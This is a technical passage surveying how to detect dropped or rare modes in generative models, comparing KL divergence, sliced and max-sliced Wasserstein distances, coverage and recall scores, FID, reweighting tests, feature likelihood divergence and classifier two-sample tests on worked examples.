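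KL also works well when P* is known and has a limited number of outcomes. *Parity Supervision as a Driver of Generalization in Quantum Generative Modeling* (2026) calculates the forward KL exactly by listing every valid outcome. It uses the forward direction because this penalises a model for giving too little probability to outcomes that matter under P*. It also splits the total into probability placed outside the valid outcomes, probability misallocated between regions, and errors in the distribution's shape within each region.

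An evaluator who can assign samples to modes can use a similar split, even when the full density is unknown. For modes that do not overlap,

KL(P*‖P̂) = KL between the mode weights + Σ_k π_k KL(P*_k‖P̂_k)

where π_k is the true weight of mode k, and P*_k and P̂_k are the two distributions within it. The first term needs only the share of real data and of model samples in each mode. In Example A, it is 0.18 nats for the model that keeps the rare cloud at a hundredth of its weight. In a model trained on 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, errors within the clouds could add about 30 nats to the total, but they would not change this term.

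## Comparing distributions through one-dimensional projections

KL divergence compares probabilities point by point, so it can be infinite for a model whose samples lie very close to real data. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Evaluators can estimate it from samples alone, and a dropped mode increases it more the further that mode lies from the model's samples. But in high dimensions an accurate estimate needs far too much data, so evaluators often project the data onto single directions and compare the projections. The choice of directions largely determines whether this comparison detects a missing mode.

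### The Wasserstein distance needs too many samples

The Wasserstein-2 distance is

W₂(P, Q)² = min E‖x − y‖²

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing draws x from P with draws y from Q. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, use the usual picture of two piles of earth, where the distance is the least effort that turns one pile into the other. With n samples from each distribution, we match every sample in one set to one in the other so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. An exact solution takes on the order of n³ steps.

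If a model of Example A with equal weights drops the cloud at −5u, half of its samples are in the wrong place. Moving each of these 10 units gives a root-mean-square distance of √(½ × 100) ≈ 7.1 over all samples. The best pairing reduces this to 6.5 by moving the half of the model's cloud that is already nearest to −5u.

This number is hard to estimate from data. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, give the typical error of an empirical distribution as n^(−1/d) for n samples in d dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, halving this error takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much data. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no other estimator is much better.

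In Example A, a fresh draw is about 41 units from the nearest of 10,000 training examples. Two samples of 10,000 from the true distribution are therefore more than 40 units apart in Wasserstein distance, and dropping half of the distribution adds only about half a unit to that distance.

### Projecting onto random directions

In one dimension the best pairing matches the smallest value with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. The sliced Wasserstein distance uses this shortcut. It is the square root of the average of W₂² between the two projected distributions, over all directions θ of length one. To compute it, an evaluator takes these steps:

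1. Draw n samples from the model and take n real examples that the model did not train on.
2. Choose L random directions. For each one, draw d independent standard Gaussian numbers and divide the resulting vector by its length.
3. Project every sample onto each direction by taking the inner product.
4. For each direction, sort both sets of projections and pair them in order.
5. Average the squared differences over all pairs and all directions, and take the square root.

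Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections*, give the computing time as proportional to L(dn + n log n), and note that it is often unclear how large L, the number of directions, should be. For the dropped cloud in Example A, 100 directions give the squared distance to within about 14%. For a dropped spike the error is about 33%, because the few directions that happen to be more closely aligned with u contribute most of the average.

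The sampling error of the sliced distance hardly depends on the dimension. *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues, 2022) proves that the distance between a distribution and a sample of n points from it shrinks as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, with a constant set by the largest variance in any direction. This theorem assumes a log-concave density, which has a single peak, so it excludes data with separate modes. For two different distributions on a bounded region, the paper proves that the sampling error shrinks as 1/√n without this assumption.

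*Minimax Confidence Intervals for the Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (2019) gives a slower worst-case rate for the Wasserstein-2 version, n^(−1/4), which also doesn't depend on the dimension. Separate modes can cause this slow rate when the projection direction shows the gap between them. Two samples of 10,000 from Example A with equal weights typically differ by about half a percentage point in the share of points in each cloud. Moving that share across the gap gives a distance of about 0.35 along u.

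### Averaging dilutes a missing mode

The average over directions removes the dimension from the sampling error, but it also shrinks the signal. If a sample moves by a vector v, its projection onto a random direction moves by an average squared amount of ‖v‖²/d. Applying this to the best pairing gives

sliced distance ≤ W₂ / √d

so in 1,000 dimensions the sliced distance is at most a thirty-second of the full one. (*Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (2026) studies such comparisons in general.) Rescaling by √d does not help, because it enlarges the sampling noise by the same factor.

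The table shows the effect on the running examples. Each model differs from the true distribution only along u, so the full Wasserstein distance equals the distance along u, which is the worst direction.

| Model | Worst direction | Average over directions |
|---|---|---|
| Example A, equal weights, one cloud dropped | 6.5 | 0.16 |
| Example A, rare cloud of weight 5% dropped | 1.8 | 0.016 |
| Example A, rare cloud of weight 1% dropped | 0.74 | 0.003 |
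| Example A, equal weights, replaced by a Gaussian with no gap | 2.3 | 0.001 |
| Example B, spike of β = 4 dropped | 1.24 | 0.0035 |
| No difference: two samples of 10,000 from the truth | at least 0.45 | 0.026 |

The value of 0.16 for the dropped half comes almost entirely from the difference in means. Nadjahi and colleagues show that the squared sliced distance is the sum of the squared sliced distance between the centred distributions and 1/d times the squared distance between their means. Here d = 1000 and the means are 5 units apart, so the second term is 25/1000 = 0.025, whose square root is 0.158. Dropping a rare cloud of weight 1% puts the means 0.1 apart and gives a sliced distance of 0.003, about a ninth of the noise between two samples.

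Dropping the spike reduces the standard deviation along u from √5 to 1, and the difference is the 1.24 in the table. A random direction has a squared inner product with u of about 1/1000, so the standard deviation along it changes by about 0.002. Dropping the spike adds about 1.2 nats to the forward KL, but the average distance over directions is far below the noise.

An evaluator can detect signals smaller than the noise level by measuring how much the noise varies. The evaluator pools the two samples, splits the pool at random into two groups and recomputes the distance, repeating this many times. With 10,000 samples from each distribution and tens of thousands of directions, the squared distance varies between splits by only about 9 × 10⁻⁶. A missing cloud of weight 5% adds 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, about thirty times as much, so this test would detect it easily. A missing cloud of weight 1% adds 1.1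 × 10⁻⁵, too close to the ordinary variation to detect reliably.

*Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) shows that, for data within a ball of radius D, replacing one of m samples changes the squared sliced distance by at most (2D)²/m. This bound keeps a few odd samples from dominating the test, but it also means that a mode accounting for only a few of the m samples has little effect.

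### Random projections look Gaussian

In the most extreme case, the fourth row of the table, the Gaussian fills the space between the clouds, yet its sliced distance to the truth is about 0.001. The distance is small because the Gaussian matches the mean and covariance of Example A, and almost every projection of Example A looks Gaussian.

Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that, under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. A projection is a weighted sum of all d coordinates, and in a random direction no single weight is large. The sum therefore behaves like the sums in the central limit theorem, even when individual coordinates are far from Gaussian.

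In Example A, projecting onto a random direction θ typically moves the centres of the two clouds from ±5 to about ±0.16, while the spread within each cloud stays at 1. The projection has two humps only if the inner product of θ and u exceeds 0.2 in absolute value, which in 1,000 dimensions happens for about two directions in ten billion. Histograms along random directions, a natural first check for missing modes, would therefore almost never show the gap.

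Nadjahi and colleagues use this fact to avoid random directions altogether. If both sets of projections are nearly Gaussian, the sliced distance is approximately

SW² ≈ (√m₂(P) − √m₂(Q))² / d + ‖mean(P) − mean(Q)‖² / d

where m₂ is the total variance, summed over all coordinates. This takes a single pass through the data. They prove that, after centring, the error vanishes as d grows if the coordinates depend only weakly on one another. Under those conditions, the average-sliced distance compares little more than the means and the total variances. An evaluator who computes it for high-dimensional data may be running a much simpler test than the name suggests.

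### Searching for the worst direction

The max-sliced Wasserstein distance takes the maximum over directions instead of the average. *Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distance and its use for GANs* (2019) introduced it with the example of two round Gaussians, one of them shifted. Only directions close to the shift show the difference, and the maximum is the value from the direction where the difference is largest. Niles-Weed and Rigollet show that the max-sliced distance equals the full Wasserstein distance if the two distributions differ only along one direction, as in the first five rows of the table.

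Nietert and colleagues analyse a common search procedure:

1. Start from some direction θ.
2. Project both samples onto θ, sort them and pair them in order, which gives matched differences xᵢ − yᵢ in the full space.
3. Keep this pairing fixed and move θ in the direction that most increases the average of (θᵀ(xᵢ − yᵢ))².
4. If θ has become longer than one, shorten it to length one.
5. Repeat from step 2 with smaller and smaller moves.

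For log-concave distributions, they prove that this search comes within an error δ of a point where no small move helps, in a number of computations that grows as δ⁻⁴. Such a point may be only a local maximum, because the problem is not convex. They also give a method that finds the global maximum, but the number of directions it has to try grows exponentially with the dimension.

The starting direction therefore matters. Along a typical random direction, the Gaussian with no gap adds about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to the squared distance, while sampling noise is about 7 × 10⁻⁴, so a search that starts there has almost no signal to follow. Better starting points are the line between the two sample means and the leading eigenvectors of the two sample covariances. In Example A, the leading eigenvector of the real data is close to u, so the search would find the gap at once. If the clouds were squeezed along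 u until the variance there was 1, none of these starting points would help.

Two results indicate that the problem extends beyond this algorithm. Niles-Weed and Rigollet prove that any algorithm that uses the data only through estimated averages needs a number of queries exponential in d to estimate the distance accurately, even when the distributions differ only on a low-dimensional subspace. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Kernel Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2024) proves that a related distance with curved projections is NP-hard to compute in the worst case. It attributes the difficulty of the ordinary max-sliced distance to both the dimension and the sample size.

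### The worst direction also finds noise

The max-sliced distance takes the maximum over all directions, so it also picks up chance differences between samples. The means of two samples of 10,000 from the same 1,000-dimensional distribution are typically √(2d/n) ≈ 0.45 apart, and the max-sliced distance is at least that large because one of the directions joins the means. A dropped cloud of weight 1% contributes 0.74, which is still above this level, but one of weight 0.1% can contribute at most √(0.001 × 100) ≈ 0.32, so it could go unnoticed.

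In *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, Montanari and Zhou (2022) prove that for pure Gaussian noise, as n and d grow at a fixed load γ, the projection of the sample that differs most from a standard Gaussian is at a Wasserstein-2 distance of 1/√γ from it, or 0.32 at γ = 10. The leading eigenvector of the sample covariance reaches this maximum, because the sample's standard deviation along it is 1 + 1/√γ instead of 1.

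Nietert and colleagues' general bound for the max-sliced distance is much looser, with a term of order d log n/√n that is above 90 for this sample size. Niles-Weed and Rigollet prove that no method can remove the noise completely. Every estimator of the Wasserstein distance has a worst-case error of order √(d/n), even if the evaluator knows that the two distributions differ along only one direction.

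With very few samples, the search can even find modes that do not exist. Montanari and Zhou cite a theorem by Bickel, Kur and Nadler for samples smaller than the dimension. Any one-dimensional distribution whose second moment is at most 1/γ − 1, where γ is the number of samples divided by the dimension, appears approximately as some projection of pure Gaussian noise. For 400 examples of such noise in 1,000 dimensions, the limit is 1.5. There is therefore a direction along which about half the examples project close to −1 and the other half close to +1, which looks like two separate modes although the noise has only one.

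Some of these misleading projections are hard to find. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, describe exactly which distributions a large class of algorithms, including gradient-based ones, can produce by choosing a projection of Gaussian noise. They suggest that a projection whose distribution is outside this set is a sign of real structure.

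A simpler safeguard is to search for the worst direction in one half of the real examples and model samples, then measure the distance along that direction in the other half. A direction that fits the noise in the first half has no special relation to the noise in the second. With 5,000 examples in each half, noise along a direction fixed in advance is about 0.04 for Gaussian projections, whereas a search over all directions in the same half would find at least 0.63 from noise alone. The split removes these false alarms, but the search can still miss the direction along which the distributions differ most.

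### Maillard and Goldt's version of the distance

Maillard and Goldt use a max-sliced distance that is not based on Wasserstein. For two one-dimensional distributions with the same mean, they define

d(P, Q) = sup |E_P f − E_Q f|

over all test functions f whose second derivative is between −1 and 1. The means have to match because a straight line has a second derivative of zero however steep it is, so a difference in means would make the distance infinite.

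For two Gaussians with mean zero and variances s² ≥ r², the distance has a simple form, which follows in three steps.

1. The function f(x) = x²/2 is allowed, and it gives (s² − r²)/2. The distance is therefore at least this large.
2. Let Y have variance r² and let Z be an independent Gaussian with variance s² − r². Then Y + Z has variance s², so E f(Y + Z) − E f(Y) is the quantity to bound.
3. A Taylor expansion of f(Y + Z) around Y has a term Z f′(Y), which averages to zero, and a remainder of at most Z²/2 in size. The remainder averages to at most (s² − r²)/2.

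The distance is therefore exactly half the difference in variance. For Gaussians in d dimensions, the largest such difference over all projections is

d_MS(P*, P̂) = ½ ‖Σ* − Σ̂‖

where ‖·‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue. This is half the largest error in variance along any direction. The distance is on the scale of variances, so its values are not comparable with those of the max-sliced Wasserstein distance. A dropped spike of β = 4 gives 2 instead of 1.24.

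The formula holds only for Gaussians. If a model drops one of the two equal clouds in Example A, the means differ and the distance is infinite. If the evaluator centres both samples first, the same three steps apply with Z equal to +5 or −5, and the distance is 12.5. But for Example A and its fitted Gaussian, half the covariance error is zero while the distance is not, so an evaluator who computes the distance from covariances alone would miss that the Gaussian fills the gap between the clouds.

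Boedihardjo (2024), in *Max-sliced 2-Wasserstein distance*, shows a similar connection to second moments for the Wasserstein version. When both distributions are symmetric, the squared max-sliced distance is bounded by a distance between the distributions of the matrices xxᵀ. The average of xxᵀ is the covariance when x has mean zero, but the full distribution of xxᵀ contains much more information than its average.

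### How the distance relates to the overlap Q

For the linear model of Example B, Maillard and Goldt calculate the distance exactly in the limit of large n and d. (If the model adds σ²I to its covariance, they add the same term to the true one.) When β is below 1 + 1/√γ,

d_MS = ½ (1/γ + 2/√γ)

and above that value

d_MS = (1 + β)(1 + √(1 + 4βγ)) / (4βγ)

When Q is close to 1, the second formula is approximately ½ √(β(1 + β)) √(1 − Q). The factor √(1 − Q) is the sine of the angle between u and each model's leading direction. Tilting the spike by a small angle creates an error in the covariance between u and another direction, and this error is proportional to the angle.

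The table gives both quantities for d = 1000.

| Training examples | β = 0.3: Q | β = 0.3: d_MS | β = 4: Q | β = 4: d_MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.997 | 0.13 |

On this basis, Maillard and Goldt present the distance as a measure of whether the model has recovered the main latent factor, but it does not always reflect recovery. For β below 1, the first formula applies at every load, so the distance never depends on β. With β = 0.3, Q rises from zero once γ passes the recovery threshold of about 11, but the distance remains exactly the same as for data with no latent factor.

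The value of 0.37 at γ = 10 comes from sampling noise in the bulk, where the largest learnt variance is 1.73 instead of 1. A model with a perfect bulk that ignored a spike of β = 0.3 would have a distance of only 0.15. By this measure it would be better than the linear model, even though the linear model has almost exactly the right variance along u. The noise falls below 0.15 only with more than about 51,000 training examples.

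Even for strong spikes, Q accounts for only part of the distance. With β = 4 and a large load, the distance is about 1.25/√γ, compared with 1/√γ without a spike. Both fall at the same rate as the data grow, so the distance would shrink almost as shown even with no factor to recover. For β = 1.2, the distance does not depend on the spike until γ = 25, when Q is already 0.94. The distance reliably detects a strong spike that a model has dropped altogether, because the omission leaves an error of β/2 that more data do not reduce.

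### Other ways to choose the directions

Several variants lie between the average and the maximum. *Distributional Sliced-Wasserstein and Applications to Generative Modeling* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2020) argues that uniform averaging wastes most of its directions, while the maximum ignores every useful direction but one. Its method searches for a distribution over directions that favours informative ones but keeps them varied. *Energy-Based Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (2023) also looks for a better choice than uniform directions, and reports that the max-sliced distance is often unstable in practice. For a missing mode, these variants dilute the signal less than a uniform average does, but they still have to find directions close to u.

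*Generalized Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2019) replaces straight projections with non-linear functions of the data, in both average and maximum versions of the distance. A suitable non-linear function could separate modes that no straight projection separates, such as a cluster surrounded by a ring. The choice of functions then matters as much as the choice of directions does for straight projections.

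Recent work extends slicing to other kinds of data. *Busemann Functions in the Wasserstein Space* (2025) constructs sliced distances for labelled data sets, so comparisons can account for the classes. *SOL* (2026) compares collections of texts. It represents each text as a distribution of points and each collection as a distribution over those distributions, and it slices at both levels. Random slices still dilute a difference confined to a few directions, so these extensions do not by themselves make a rare missing mode easier to detect.

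### What sliced distances do well

The average-sliced distance detects errors well when they affect many directions at once. If a model's samples had 10% too little variance in every direction, each projection would have a standard deviation of 0.95 instead of 1, and the sliced distance would be 0.05, twice the noise between two samples of 10,000. The kernel estimate from the discussion of held-out loss, whose samples have variance 2.7 in every direction, has a sliced distance of 0.64 to the truth. About a hundred random directions would be enough to detect either error.

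Nietert and colleagues found that the error from using only L random directions can shrink as the dimension d grows. Their bound on this error is proportional to 1/√(Ld) when the means and the largest variances stay bounded. But the squared distance for a dropped cloud shrinks faster, as 1/d, so the smaller error does not make missing modes easier to detect.

Unlike the KL divergence, sliced distances stay finite when the model and the data lie on different surfaces. They need only samples, so they work for GANs. They also have usable gradients, so developers can use them as a training objective.

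Sliced distances also have the advantage of tolerating corrupted data. Suppose a fraction ε of the training examples is arbitrary and the clean data has variance at most s² in every direction. For the max-sliced version of the Wasserstein-1 distance, which averages distances instead of squared distances, Nietert and colleagues prove that one can still recover the clean distribution to within about s√ε, whatever the dimension. For the full Wasserstein distance, the corresponding error grows with √d. The proof uses the fact that two distributions with bounded variance that differ in only a fraction ε of their probability must be close in sliced distance. Removing a mode of weight ε from a distribution produces such a pair, so the property that makes sliced distances robust to a few bad examples also limits how much a rare missing mode can increase them.

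## Searching for missing modes directly

A KL divergence or a sliced distance averages over the whole distribution, so it barely changes when a rare mode disappears. An evaluator can instead check, for each kind of real example, whether the model produces anything like it. Evaluators usually compare images in the feature space of a trained network, where images with similar content are close together. The two most common networks are Inception-v3, trained to classify photographs, and DINOv2, trained on unlabelled images.

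### What recent evaluations found

*The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh et al., 2026) compares 32 versions of image generators on ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes. It measures the distance in DINOv2 features from each real image to the nearest of 100,000 generated images. The average of these distances is called Chamfer-Coverage, and a low value means that the model produces something close to most real images.

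The GANs BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL scored 70.7 and 62.6. The diffusion model DiT-XL/2 scored 53.9, and the best model, a one-step generator, scored 51.8. Vashist and colleagues conclude that few-step generators still trail DiT-XL/2, but on coverage alone a few of the one-step models in their table are ahead of it. The table has no score for fresh real images, so it ranks the models but doesn't show how much of ImageNet each one misses.

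Other measures rank the models differently. Recall is the share of real images that lie close to at least one generated image. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports recall of 0.62 and 0.58 for its two large one-step models, against 0.57 for DiT-XL/2, and cites this as evidence of mode coverage at ImageNet scale. Vashist and colleagues measured recall of 0.31 for the large Drifting model and 0.35 for DiT-XL/2, using DINOv2 features and a single nearest neighbour.

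*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six measures of coverage on artificial problems with known answers. In one problem, nine of ten modes disappeared, either one at a time or all together by fading gradually. Only two measures behaved correctly in both versions: the coverage score (defined in the section on neighbourhood tests) and a probabilistic form of recall. All six failed when two distributions differed greatly in one dimension and not at all in many others, as in Example A. The scores also changed with the size of the data set, in many cases even at around 10,000 examples.

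### Counting samples in each mode

If the evaluator knows the modes, counting is the simplest test.

1. Train a classifier that assigns each example to a mode.
2. Run it on held-out real examples and on N samples from the model.
3. Compare the share of each mode in the two sets.

If the model gives a mode weight w, the probability that all N samples miss it is close to e^(−wN), by the same formula as for training sets. This probability is about 5% when wN = 3. If no sample lands in the mode, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that w is below 3/N.

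The table applies this to a mode whose true weight is 0.001. The two rows for half the true weight assume a one-sided test at the 5% level that detects the shortfall nine times in ten.

| Conclusion about a mode of true weight 0.001 | Model samples needed |
|---|---|
| The model gives it less than 0.001, after no hits | 3,000 |
| The same, when checking 1,000 such modes at once | 9,900 |
| The model gives it half its true weight, which is known | 26,000 |
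| The same, with the true weight estimated from as many real examples | 51,000 |
| The model gives it less than a hundredth of its true weight, after no hits | 300,000 |

The second row allows for classes missed by chance. In 3,000 samples from a perfect model with 1,000 equally common classes, about 50 classes would have no samples.

Classifier errors can hide a missing mode. Suppose a rare class makes up 0.1% of the data, and the classifier wrongly assigns 0.1% of the common images to it. A model that never generates the class still gets about 10 hits in 10,000 samples, which is how many images of the class a perfect model should generate. When the count is small, the evaluator should look at the images that were counted as hits.

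Counting labelled classes is also a weak test of class-conditional generators, because the user chooses the class. Such a model can produce all 1,000 ImageNet classes and still miss modes within them, such as images of swarms in a butterfly class.

When the modes are unknown, the evaluator can divide the feature space into regions and count the real and generated samples in each. *MIRA* (2026) describes PQMass, which compares the two sets of counts with a chi-squared test. The version used in *Beyond χ²* (2026) picks random seed points from the pooled samples and assigns every sample to its nearest seed. It averages the result over many random divisions and finds the level expected by chance by shuffling the labels "real" and "generated".

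This method can also miss rare modes. With 100 seeds drawn from a pool of equal numbers of real and generated samples, a mode of weight 0.001 that the model lacks supplies a seed in only about 5% of divisions. In the other divisions, its examples share regions with examples from common modes, and the shortfall is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the counts.

### Precision, recall and coverage

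Neighbourhood tests need no list of modes. Let x₁, …, x_N be the features of real examples and y₁, …, y_M those of model samples. Around each point, draw a ball B whose radius r is the distance to the point's k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. Then

precision = share of the yⱼ that lie in some ball B(xᵢ, r(xᵢ))

recall = share of the xᵢ that lie in some ball B(yⱼ, r(yⱼ))

coverage = share of the xᵢ whose own ball B(xᵢ, r(xᵢ)) contains some yⱼ

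Precision measures whether the samples are realistic. Recall and the coverage score measure whether the samples cover the real data, and they differ only in whether the balls are centred on real or generated points.

That difference matters for outliers, because a model sample far from the others has a huge ball that can contain many real examples. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) shows this with 25,000 draws from a 32-dimensional Gaussian. The experiment shifted the model's samples away from the real data and placed one bad sample on the opposite side. The ball around the bad sample grew with the shift until it covered the real data and raised recall.

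*M3-Score* (2026), a study of generated radiology images, warns that recall can also rise when generated samples are removed. The study deleted a growing share of the generated set, which left the remaining samples further apart and so enlarged the balls around them. Coverage, which uses balls around the real samples instead, moved in the right direction in all twelve layers of the feature network.

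The coverage score can also largely miss a dropped mode if the mode is rare, as Example A with a rare cloud shows. Take 10,000 real examples, about 500 of them (5%) from the rare cloud, and 10,000 samples from a model that drops this cloud. With k = 5, more than half of the 500 still count as covered, because they are sparse and their balls are large enough to reach samples in the common cloud. The score falls from about 0.97, the expected value for a perfect model, to about 0.95. An evaluator could detect the fall by also computing the score between two real samples of the same size, but most readers would take 0.95 for an excellent result.

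Recall and the coverage score also miss modes that the model produces too rarely, because a single nearby sample is enough for a real example to count as covered. Vashist and colleagues showed this with sets made only of real ImageNet photographs. When they raised the share of 100 classes from 10% to 90%, leaving 10% for the other 900, recall rose from 0.71 to 0.74. Removing classes altogether did lower recall, from 0.71 with all 1,000 classes to 0.36 with 100.

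The choice of k changes recall as much as a real difference between models would. For one generator, recall was 0.44 with k = 1, 0.70 with k = 3 and 0.91 with k = 10. Recall values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same k, features and sample sizes.

Two newer scores deal with thinned modes. Clipped Coverage, by Salvy and colleagues, counts the model samples in each real example's ball, gives full credit only if there are at least k, and rescales the average so that replacing 30% of the samples with noise lowers a perfect score to 0.7. The score in *CADMA* (2026) is the largest share of real examples that can each be paired with a different model sample from their own ball. A CIFAR-10 test in that paper moved samples from nine classes into the tenth. The average error against the expected score was 0.25 for recall, 0.24 for the coverage score, 0.05 for Clipped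 Coverage and 0.04 for the pairing score.

The pairing also shows which real examples have no partner. For StyleGAN-XL trained on CIFAR-10, these included roosters and old-style aircraft, while the model made too many red cars.

Salvy and colleagues applied their calibrated scores to published models, and the best results were only about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and on the FFHQ faces. A set of 40% real images and 60% noise would score 0.4. A model's score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the modes are missing, because samples with slightly wrong detail can also fall outside every ball.

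A rare mode is hard to detect from an overall score, even a well-calibrated one. Salvy and colleagues added photographs of trucks to a real set of 20,000 images and none to the generated set. Clipped Coverage fell as the share of trucks in the real set rose to 0.125%, or about 25 images. But missing those trucks lowers the score by only about 0.001, and the researchers found a standard deviation of just under 0.01 between repeated samples of 50,000. Someone evaluating a single model would need to look at the uncovered images instead of the overall score.

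### Why FID can miss modes and copying

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, is the most widely used measure for image generators. The evaluator computes Inception features for real and generated images, fits a Gaussian to each set, and calculates

FID = ‖m − m̂‖² + tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(ΣΣ̂)^(1/2))

from the two means and covariances. This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two Gaussians. It uses only means and covariances, so if the features are the coordinates of Example A, the single Gaussian that fills the gap between the clouds scores exactly 0.

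With the same features, dropping one of two equal clouds gives an FID of 42, dropping a 5% cloud gives 2.2, and dropping a 1% cloud gives 0.18. Sampling error alone gives an FID of about 50 between two samples of 10,000 from the true distribution, so a single FID value means little without that baseline.

The effect of sample size is smaller in Inception features but still visible. Vashist and colleagues compared random subsets of real ImageNet images with the full training set and got an FID of 4.13 with 10,000 images and 0.85 with 50,000. They argue that a low FID is poor evidence that a model has learnt the whole distribution. But a random subset of 10,000 contains about ten images of each class, so this experiment mostly measures the effect of sample size.

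Their test with missing classes is more relevant, and FID did well in it. The score rose from 0.76 with all the classes to 7.8 with half of them and 35 with only 100 classes. Removing many classes shifts the mean and covariance of the features, and FID measures such shifts well.

The Fréchet test does much worse when the missing data barely changes the mean. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) divided data into ten clusters and deleted half of the cluster whose removal moved the mean least. The Fréchet test and all the kernel tests, which compare average similarities between samples, rarely detected the deletion.

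FID becomes even less informative when developers train against it. Vashist and colleagues list a version of the generator JiT-H trained to minimise the Fréchet distance in Inception features. Its FID improved from the original's 1.65 to 0.39, but its recall fell from 0.40 to 0.33 and its Chamfer-Coverage also got worse. The new version generates in one step instead of 99, which may explain part of the decline.

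A model can also get a good FID by copying its training data. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose et al., 2023) considers a program that returns CIFAR-10 training images. Its FID is 0 when measured against the training set, as is standard. Even against held-out test images, its FID was better than that of the best generative models of the time.

### Reweighting the real data

*Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods* (Ravuri, Rey and colleagues, 2023) presents a three-step test that identifies the real examples a model cannot produce.

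1. Compute the average feature vector of the model's samples.
2. Give each held-out real example a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted average of the real features equals the model's average. Among all such weights, choose those closest to equal.
3. List the examples with weights at or near zero.

If the model never generates a cat, the average of its features contains nothing specific to cats. A weighted average of the real features can match it only if the cats get zero weight. Ravuri and colleagues prove that this reweighting detects a missing mode when no mixture of that mode's features lies in the space spanned by the features of the other modes. This is approximately true of classes in good image features.

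The test used artificial "models" made of CIFAR-10 training images with up to eight of the ten classes removed. Recall gave the missing classes far too much weight. The coverage score did better but still overestimated their weight when several classes were missing. The new weights were the most accurate with both feature networks tested, although neither network had been trained on CIFAR-10.

The simplest version of the test can miss a dropped mode. If three equally common clouds are evenly spaced along a line and the model drops the middle one, the model's average does not change. Equal weights therefore already satisfy the condition, and the test does not detect the missing cloud.

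A second version can distinguish such cases by comparing average similarities to a set of reference images instead of average features. Ravuri and colleagues used 1,024 reference images in their CIFAR-10 experiments. In a test where two groups of classes appeared in the wrong proportions, the next-best measure had an error 29% to 212% larger.

On trained ImageNet models, this version showed gaps within classes. BigGAN-deep and a cascaded diffusion model both had trouble with swarms of monarch butterflies, and BigGAN-deep also had trouble with butterflies that fill most of the picture.

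Sampling settings also had a large effect. GAN users can restrict the input noise to its most common values, which improves typical samples but reduces variety. When Ravuri and colleagues tightened this restriction from 1.0 to 0.2 for BigGAN-deep, the number of real examples with zero weight rose from 14 to 3,420.

### Feature likelihood divergence

Jiralerspong and colleagues combined coverage, realism and copying in one score, the feature likelihood divergence (FLD).

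1. Compute features for the model samples, the training images and the test images.
2. Place a Gaussian blob on each model sample.
3. Choose the width of each blob separately, so that together the blobs make the training images as probable as possible. If a sample copies a training image, its blob shrinks almost to a point.
4. Measure how probable the test images are under the blobs, and multiply the average log-probability by −100/d. Subtract a constant so that a perfect model scores zero.

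A lower score is better. A missing mode raises the score because the test images from that mode lie far from every blob. Copying also raises it because the shrunken blobs contribute almost nothing to the probability of new images. On CIFAR-10, the score fell steadily as the generated set included more classes.

Because the score estimates the forward KL divergence, it has the same weakness with rare modes. Dropping the 5% cloud in Example A raises that divergence by 2.3 nats. With d = 1000 and a perfect density estimate, this adds 0.23 to the FLD, while the best GAN and the best diffusion-type model on CIFAR-10 differed by 1.0. Jiralerspong and colleagues found that the FLD depends more on image quality than on variety, and more on variety than on copying, so slightly sharper images can offset a lost mode. The probabilities of individual test images are more informative, because the least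 probable images may belong to the same mode.

### Classifiers and the birthday test

Another way to compare real and generated examples is to train a classifier to tell them apart, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab examined in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2017). The evaluator trains the classifier on half of the examples and measures its accuracy on the other half. An accuracy clearly above 50% shows that the distributions differ.

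The best possible accuracy for a classifier that tells real data from model samples is ½ plus half the total variation distance. If a model of Example A drops a 5% cloud and is otherwise perfect, this is 52.5%. With 20,000 held-out examples, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is only about 0.35 percentage points, so a good classifier detects the loss easily. For a missing mode of weight 0.001, the best accuracy is 50.05%, and the evaluator would need about 2.7 million held-out examples to detect the difference even half the time.

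The real examples that the classifier most confidently labels as real give more information than its accuracy, because if a mode is missing, they should come from that mode. But if the generated images contain even a small artefact, such as a compression pattern, the classifier can reach high accuracy without using the modes at all. *LatentDiff* (2026) compares collections of millions of images and describes what one has that another lacks. It does this with the units of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks image features into separate concepts, and with captions. Using both methods recovered more of the missing modes than using either alone.

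Arora and Zhang proposed the birthday test for GANs in 2017. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. Similarly, if a model can produce K equally likely images, a batch of about 1.2√K samples has an even chance of containing a duplicate. The evaluator draws a batch, uses a program to find the most similar pairs, and checks by eye whether any are duplicates. If most batches of 400 contain a duplicate, this suggests that the model can produce about 115,000 distinct images. Arora and Zhang found duplicate faces in batches of several hundred samples from some GANs.

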